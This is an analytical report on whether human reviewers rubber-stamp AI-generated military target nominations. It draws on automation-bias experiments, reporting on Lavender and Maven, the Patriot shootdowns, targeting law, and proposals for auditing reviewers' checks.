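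The less confident messages may have led students to overrule the aid when it was right. But the groups were very small, and Zhou did not measure how carefully students examined the X-rays. The result is weak evidence that graded alerts reduce checking, but it is a reason to test them before using them.

A larger experiment also found no overall benefit from confidence information. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly" confident (90% accurate) or "somewhat" confident (60% accurate). The two labels were about equally common, so four-fifths of the wrong recommendations were labelled "somewhat" confident.

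When the aid was labeled only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more of its wrong recommendations. But they also rejected more of the correct ones, and overall they were no more accurate than students who saw no confidence labels. The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid without helping them tell good advice from bad.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which an automated aid advised pilots about ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it without looking at anything else, and many reported doing so. Confidence information can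 therefore reduce how often people follow wrong advice without making them check more, and pilots who use it this way will also reject any low-confidence advice that is right.

### Explaining the recommendation

The experiment on choosing vehicles also compared a basic display with one that explained how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and found the task easier, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones.

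This is surprising because students could have used the explanation to find the aid's mistakes. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for instance, the map showed the rain but the graph of the aid's calculations did not. The researchers did not record where students looked, so they can't tell whether students failed to compare the two or compared them badly. If a target-recognition aid had the same effect, operators would approve genuine targets faster but approve just as many wrong ones.

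Explanations may also restore some trust in an aid that raises many false alarms. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that a more transparent aid may reduce the cry-wolf effect. That is useful if operators are dismissing alerts without checking them, but greater trust could equally lead them to accept unchecked alerts.

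*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) is closer to target recognition and examines how people follow explanations from several drones at once. In the study, 78 online workers each watched one of five videos of a simulated search mission, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The screen showed a map, video from the drones and short explanations of what each drone was doing, for example that it had detected a person and was following them.

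In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person. Of the workers who saw it, 81% reported looking at the drone's video or wanting to. Yet the group as a whole correctly understood, on average, only 23% of the details the researchers asked about, compared with 62.5% in a video where the drone was right. Five of the seven experienced people also accepted the drone's identification. Several workers said objects in the video were hard to recognize, so some may have looked carefully and still been unable to tell what the object was.

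When two drones reported events at the same time, most workers said they watched at least one of the videos, but only about 20% said they watched both. This is probably the most useful result for military operators, because it shows that checking can suffer when even two recommendations coincide. However, the result relies on workers' own accounts of what they watched, and the videos kept playing whether or not they had finished looking.

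Every participant in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study saw an explanation, so the study can't support their conclusion that the explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' errors. Shorter explanations may have helped workers understand what happened, since 64% understood both events with a brief version and 48% with a detailed one, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

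The detailed version put still pictures from the drone's camera next to the explanation so that people could check it without looking elsewhere on the screen. Some workers then looked at those pictures instead of the video. This is faster, but the software chose the pictures. An operator who sees only the frame in which a lorry looks most like a launcher has weaker evidence than one who watches the video and sees the lorry drive up to a sawmill.

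Some research supports Fok's argument that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if verifying the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. It also cites evidence that people rely less blindly on an aid if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

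A target-recognition system could show the operator the raw image first and add the aid's box around the suspected target only after the operator records a judgment. Every operator would then have to look at the image. But this would take longer, and operators who knew the system showed only images with a suspected target would still expect to find one.

### Warnings about errors and responsibility

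Written instructions are easy to introduce, but they seem to do little to improve decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked 93 people, most of them students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and the participant chose five. The dashboard misjudged three of the ten, which participants could discover only by opening the applicants' profiles.

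One group received only basic instructions. Another also received a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. A third learned that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, participants who received it opened an average of 15 detailed profile pages, compared with eight in the group with basic instructions. For the second job, they opened an average of 2.3 transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 1.2. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups.

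The warning did not lead to significantly better choices. Participants who received it chose an average of 4.4 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while those with basic instructions chose 4.1 for the first job and 4.5 for the second. With scores already above four, there was little room for improvement. For the second job, participants also spent some of the extra effort on the chatbot transcripts, although the dashboard's errors were visible in the profiles instead. An operator who responds to a general warning by opening more windows may likewise miss the one that shows the error.

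People who had received the warning nevertheless rated their decisions higher (4.3 on a five-point scale) than those with basic instructions did (3.7). An organization that judged the warning by asking its staff would therefore have overestimated how well it worked.

The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more or choose significantly better. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in an experiment may already expect the researchers to evaluate them, which would leave little for the notice to add. In earlier research they describe, people made responsible for their overall performance checked more and made better decisions. They also cite evidence that responsibility improves performance when it covers how people reach a decision, but not when it covers only the outcome. If that holds for targeting, asking operators to record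 what they saw in the imagery should improve their performance more than having them sign a statement that the decision is theirs.

Instructions may work better when they explain why people follow wrong advice. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

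### Lack of sleep

In one AutoCAMS experiment, people checked an aid more when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At night, they opened 97% of the readings needed to test each diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

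The students who worked at night also caught more errors. The aid made its first mistake at the end of the second session, which half of the students did at night. One of those 16 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with seven of the 16 who worked during the day. A difference this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and took more care to compensate, or that they checked more to stay awake. But the students found the night session more tiring and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Those whose aid was the most automated also had more trouble diagnosing faults when they went back to working without it.

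The AutoCAMS result does not justify keeping operators awake to make them check more. In the two-hour drone simulation described earlier, tired students let more pictures expire unopened. The AutoCAMS students worked through only one night, and their workload may have been low enough to leave time for extra checks. An operator who was both tired and busy might neglect checks instead.

### Adding a second reviewer

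The available evidence gives little reason to expect that adding a second person would greatly improve checking, though that person could catch errors the first one misses. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people who worked alone.

One reason could be that the same errors are hard for everyone. In the earlier example with 30 easy errors and 20 hard ones, an operator who opened all the imagery would catch 30 of the 50 on average. A second operator with the same abilities would raise the total to about 35. If every error had the same 60% chance of being noticed, the second operator would raise the total to 42.

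People may also check less when they know someone else is checking. Suppose an operator working alone opens the imagery for 80% of recommendations and notices 60% of the errors in those. That operator catches 48% of all errors. If two operators each open only 50% because they count on each other, and they choose independently, together they catch 51%, only three percentage points more than the operator working alone.

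A second reviewer can also increase the number of missed targets. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations and either can block a strike, together they may reject almost 10%. A commander who considers a wrong strike far worse than a missed target might accept this increase, but only if the second review catches enough errors.

A second reviewer will probably add more if they decide before seeing the first person's answer or the aid's verdict. In Baker and colleagues' simulated teams, every member had seen the aid's verdict. Using a different source, such as a radar image, should help further.

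## Do military reviewers rubber-stamp machine target nominations?

Some reviewers probably have, but the public evidence doesn't show how often. Most of that evidence comes from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously, and from armed forces describing their own rules. Outsiders have no logs of what reviewers opened before approving a nomination.

### The reports about Lavender

The best-known allegation comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to mark people as suspected militants. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reported that one person with knowledge of Lavender told the Guardian it had produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak.

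Lavender scored how likely each person was to belong to a militant group, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score. To check a nomination, an officer would mainly have opened intelligence records rather than raw imagery, but the officer could also have accepted it without checking.

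One source in Abraham's article, excerpted by Longreads (2024), said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Abraham wrote that early in the war, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said the check took "just a few seconds".

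What the officers checked is more revealing than how long they took, because an officer who spent an hour confirming that each target was male would catch no more errors than one who took 20 seconds. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of 10%, according to an article from West Point's Lieber Institute. If 100 of 1,000 marked people were not militants, and ten of those 100 were women, checking each target's sex would remove those ten and leave 90 wrong names among the 990 approved. The error rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%.

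The IDF disputes this account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an authorized intelligence officer must approve the analyst's identification before an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that a person's inclusion in Lavender "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify them as a target.

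These statements describe what the rules require. They leave out how long reviews lasted, how many nominations reviewers refused, and whether everyone followed the rules during the first weeks of the war. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews, and suggests that the army was describing how the process should work while the soldiers were describing how it worked in practice.

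The Washington Post investigation supports part of each account. It reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Habsora, a related tool also known as the Gospel, could take from three minutes to five hours. But two people said that at the start of the war the army cut the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence required for a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

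*What is Human in Judgment?* cites this investigation when it says that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". That seems too strong, because the investigation shows that some reviews took much longer but also repeats the claim about checking only the target's sex. The two reports also can't be counted as fully independent confirmation, because most of the sources are anonymous and some may have spoken to both publications.

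Outside organizations haven't been able to settle the question. Human Rights Watch said in *Gaza* that it could not document when and where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, wrote in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

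If the reports are accurate, they may describe a policy more than a psychological bias. An officer whose superiors require only a check of the target's sex can approve a wrong nomination without trusting the software. Training officers to resist automation bias would do little to change such a policy. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the related argument that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept.

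### What the pace of strikes can show

Elliott also tried to infer the quality of review from the number of strikes. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimated that about ten military lawyers were available to assess targets at any time and thought it implausible that so few could review that many targets diligently.

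By those figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That might be enough for a rocket launch site the army had struck before, but very little for a home with an unknown number of people inside. Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war. It is also hard to tell from the number of lawyers whether intelligence analysts had opened the evidence earlier in the process.

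Cox, a former military lawyer, made a related objection in a comment on Elliott's article. Cox had taken part in thousands of target reviews and had sometimes noticed problems that would otherwise have led to civilian deaths. But Cox argued that having a lawyer review every file is a best practice that isn't always possible, and that its absence does not prove an army is careless.

The number of staff doesn't show how long reviews took. According to the Washington Post investigation, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the Israeli target center. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours of work. Three minutes each would take 1,850 hours, which is less than one day's work for 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Five hours each would take them 77 days. The soldiers had other work, and the names did not all arrive at once, but a shortage of staff alone would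 not explain reviews of only 20 seconds.

### Maven in Syria and Iran

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. It reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack, which killed two men and took off the arm of a third. The survivor, a farm laborer named Barakat, said they were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

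The software correctly detected a vehicle. Checking its label against the video would have confirmed the detection but not shown who was inside. The decision to attack also depended on judging the vehicle hostile, and public accounts don't show what evidence the commander examined before making that judgment.

Maven had a much larger role in the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons to attack them. The Decoder reported that Claude, an Anthropic AI model used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

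The military has promoted Maven as faster and needing fewer staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. If the smaller team handled the same number of targets, each member would be responsible for about 100 times as many as before. Whether that leaves enough time for checking depends on how much of the old work the software has removed. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on the average nomination in the war against Iran, or what share they refused.

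On the first day of that war, a missile struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, reportedly killing between 165 and more than 170 people, most of them children. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. US officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A preliminary military investigation found that the strike coordinates relied on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

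Reports differ on whether reviewers had reason to suspect a mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. They could have noticed the problem by comparing old satellite pictures with current ones, which showed added walls and a separate entrance. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

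If CNN's sources are right, officials had a clear reason to check and chose not to. That would be a serious failure of review, but not necessarily a case of people trusting an AI's recommendation, because nobody has publicly shown that an AI nominated the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the military's systems did not share the note with the people planning the strike. Reviewers might therefore have read every document attached to the target without finding the mistake, though a recent satellite picture could have exposed it.

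The Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026).

### The Patriot shootdowns

Official investigations have revealed more about two older accidents involving the Patriot, a US air defense missile system. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistakenly reported a ballistic missile.

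A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, likewise concluded that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. These findings are good evidence that an army can teach people to accept an automated classification, but weaker evidence about analysts who have time to check other sources.

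The accidents also show why a low false alarm rate may not be enough. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main phase of the war, but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose the system had detected all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms, so only about 69% of its missile alerts would have been correct. Crews who expected a heavy missile attack would have overestimated how reliable the alerts were.

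The Patriot followed fixed rules instead of learning from data. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that such systems can improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. Airspace crowded with friendly jets was a difficult setting for software designed to stop missiles.

Distrusting a system when it is correct can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. A rule that simply encouraged crews to overrule their software would not have prevented this, though it might have helped the Tornado.

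### What the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

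Article 57 places the duty on people, though it doesn't mention software. A recommendation can be part of the evidence they consider and may help them verify a target by bringing together records they would otherwise miss, but they must still look at other evidence when feasible. The ICRC has argued that AI should support human decisions about the use of force, not replace them.

The law sets no minimum review time. Several countries, including the United Kingdom, interpret "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A missile crew under attack may have only a minute, but an army that plans to bomb a man in his home will often have much longer. A 20-second check is then much harder to defend, especially if the raw intelligence is readily available.

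Elliott and Cox disagreed about how this applied to Gaza. Cox pointed out that soldiers defending troops under attack may use faster procedures than those planning a strike in advance, though the laws of war apply to both. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on October 8, 2023, and that many of the targets it struck in the first week were probably not urgent. If so, the army could have taken more time to verify them. Investigators would have to examine individual strikes to decide whether the army complied with the law, because a careful review of one target doesn't make up for a careless review of another.

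The legal duty is also stricter in one respect than the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. Under that calculation, it may be better to accept recommendations without checking them when nearly all are correct. But a commander can't rely on overall accuracy if a feasible check would show that a particular person is a civilian.

Military rules can add requirements. The IDF's procedure requires analysts to independently examine the basis of a suggestion from Habsora, so an analyst who approved a building without that examination would have been complacent, even if the building was a military target.

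### From the laboratory to war

If a military unit approves 99% of nominations after an average of 20 seconds each, its reviewers may be accepting whatever the software proposes, or they may be experts who have followed the same targets for weeks and need only confirm that nothing has changed. Even perfect reviewers would approve nearly all nominations if nearly all were correct, as the earlier calculation about agreement showed.

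We can learn more from the approval rate if someone has independently measured the error rate. If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 1% of all nominations, they can catch at most a tenth of the errors. If 0.5% are wrong, the same rejections could include every error. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, has said lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the software's nominations. This shows that approval was not always automatic, but not what share of errors they caught.

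Experiments can't supply the missing numbers, because officers at war might check more or less than people in a laboratory. The risk of killing a family should make an officer more careful than a student who would only lose a few points for accepting a wrong recommendation. But officers may also check less because they fear letting an enemy escape. One source told the Guardian that everyone in the unit had lost people in Hamas's attack on October 7, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier" to approve targets.

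Training should help, since West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. But the soldier's account of poorly trained troops using Lavender suggests that an army at war may not assign its best-trained people to every review.

Several stages of approval can also catch more errors if later reviewers examine the evidence for themselves. If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each independently notice 60% of errors, together they catch about 94%. If the second and third reviewers only read the analyst's summary and notice nothing new, the total stays at 60%. The Washington Post reported that Israeli analysts could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. That would have made it harder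 for commanders to know which nominations needed a second look.

Military reviewers probably get much worse feedback than Schuler's students, who learned within seconds whether they had been right. A reviewer may never find out who died in a strike. Even when survivors complain, as Barakat did, the military may reject the complaint or keep its findings secret, so other reviewers can't learn from the case.

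Reviewers may also not know how accurate the current list is. According to Elliott, +972's sources said the Israeli army broadened Lavender's search criteria during the first weeks of the war. If 90% of the 1,000 highest-scoring people were militants, but only 50% of the next 1,000 were, extending the list to all 2,000 would lower its accuracy to 70%. Reviewers who had learned from the first group that the software was usually right would trust it too much.

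Pressure for output may reduce checking further. Sources told the Guardian that before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, but that superiors later shouted at them to "bring us more targets". This account is plausible because extra work reduced checking in the simulated chemical plant. The experiment can't show how much checking fell in a real targeting center, where the threat of punishment or loyalty within a close unit may have stronger effects than a third task on a screen.

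Some wartime checks may also draw on the same data as the nomination. A soldier told the Washington Post that the army used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but they could only show that the person at home was the person on the list. If Lavender had wrongly labeled that person a militant, a correct match would not reveal the error and might make the officer more confident in the label.

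The accounts from Gaza therefore describe heavy workloads, little feedback and few independent sources, all conditions in which experiments would lead us to expect weak checking. This makes the claims of rubber-stamping more believable, but it can't confirm them or show how common the practice was.

### What an audit would need

At a US congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether investigators can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. To audit the human part of those decisions, investigators would need at least four kinds of record:

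| Record | If reviewers approve blindly | If reviewers check quickly but well |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened before approval | They open none, or only a summary | They open the evidence most likely to expose an error |
| Time spent on each source | It hardly varies | It rises when sources conflict |
| Refusals | They are rare or unrelated to actual errors | They include most of the wrong nominations |
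| Responses to planted errors | Reviewers approve nearly all of them | Reviewers refuse most of them |

The most direct way to detect skipped checks would be to log which sources reviewers open. Software that lets an analyst double-click on a prediction to see its source documents can record the click, the time and the documents shown. Investigators should also find out what the reviewer had already seen, since someone who studied the raw evidence the day before may have good reason not to reopen it.

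Investigators could not tell from the log whether reviewers understood what they saw. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people sometimes opened all the necessary readings and still missed a contradiction. Planted errors are a better test. If a team approves all 20 of 20 planted errors, investigators can be 95% confident that it would catch no more than about 14% of similar errors. If it catches 30 out of 50, the true share it would catch is probably between about 46% and 74%.

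The planted cases should resemble mistakes that happen in war, such as a militant's old address or a military building that has become a school. They must never lead to an attack, so a separate team could use closed cases or remove each planted nomination immediately after the reviewer decides. Investigators would then need to compare the results with how often reviewers refuse correct nominations, because a team that refuses everything would catch every planted error but be useless as a reviewer.

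Armies have good reasons to keep some of these records secret, but an independent investigator with security clearance could examine them and publish totals without revealing sources or targets. For the Minab strike, the records could show which warnings appeared on the platform, who dismissed them, and whether anyone opened a recent satellite image before approving the target.
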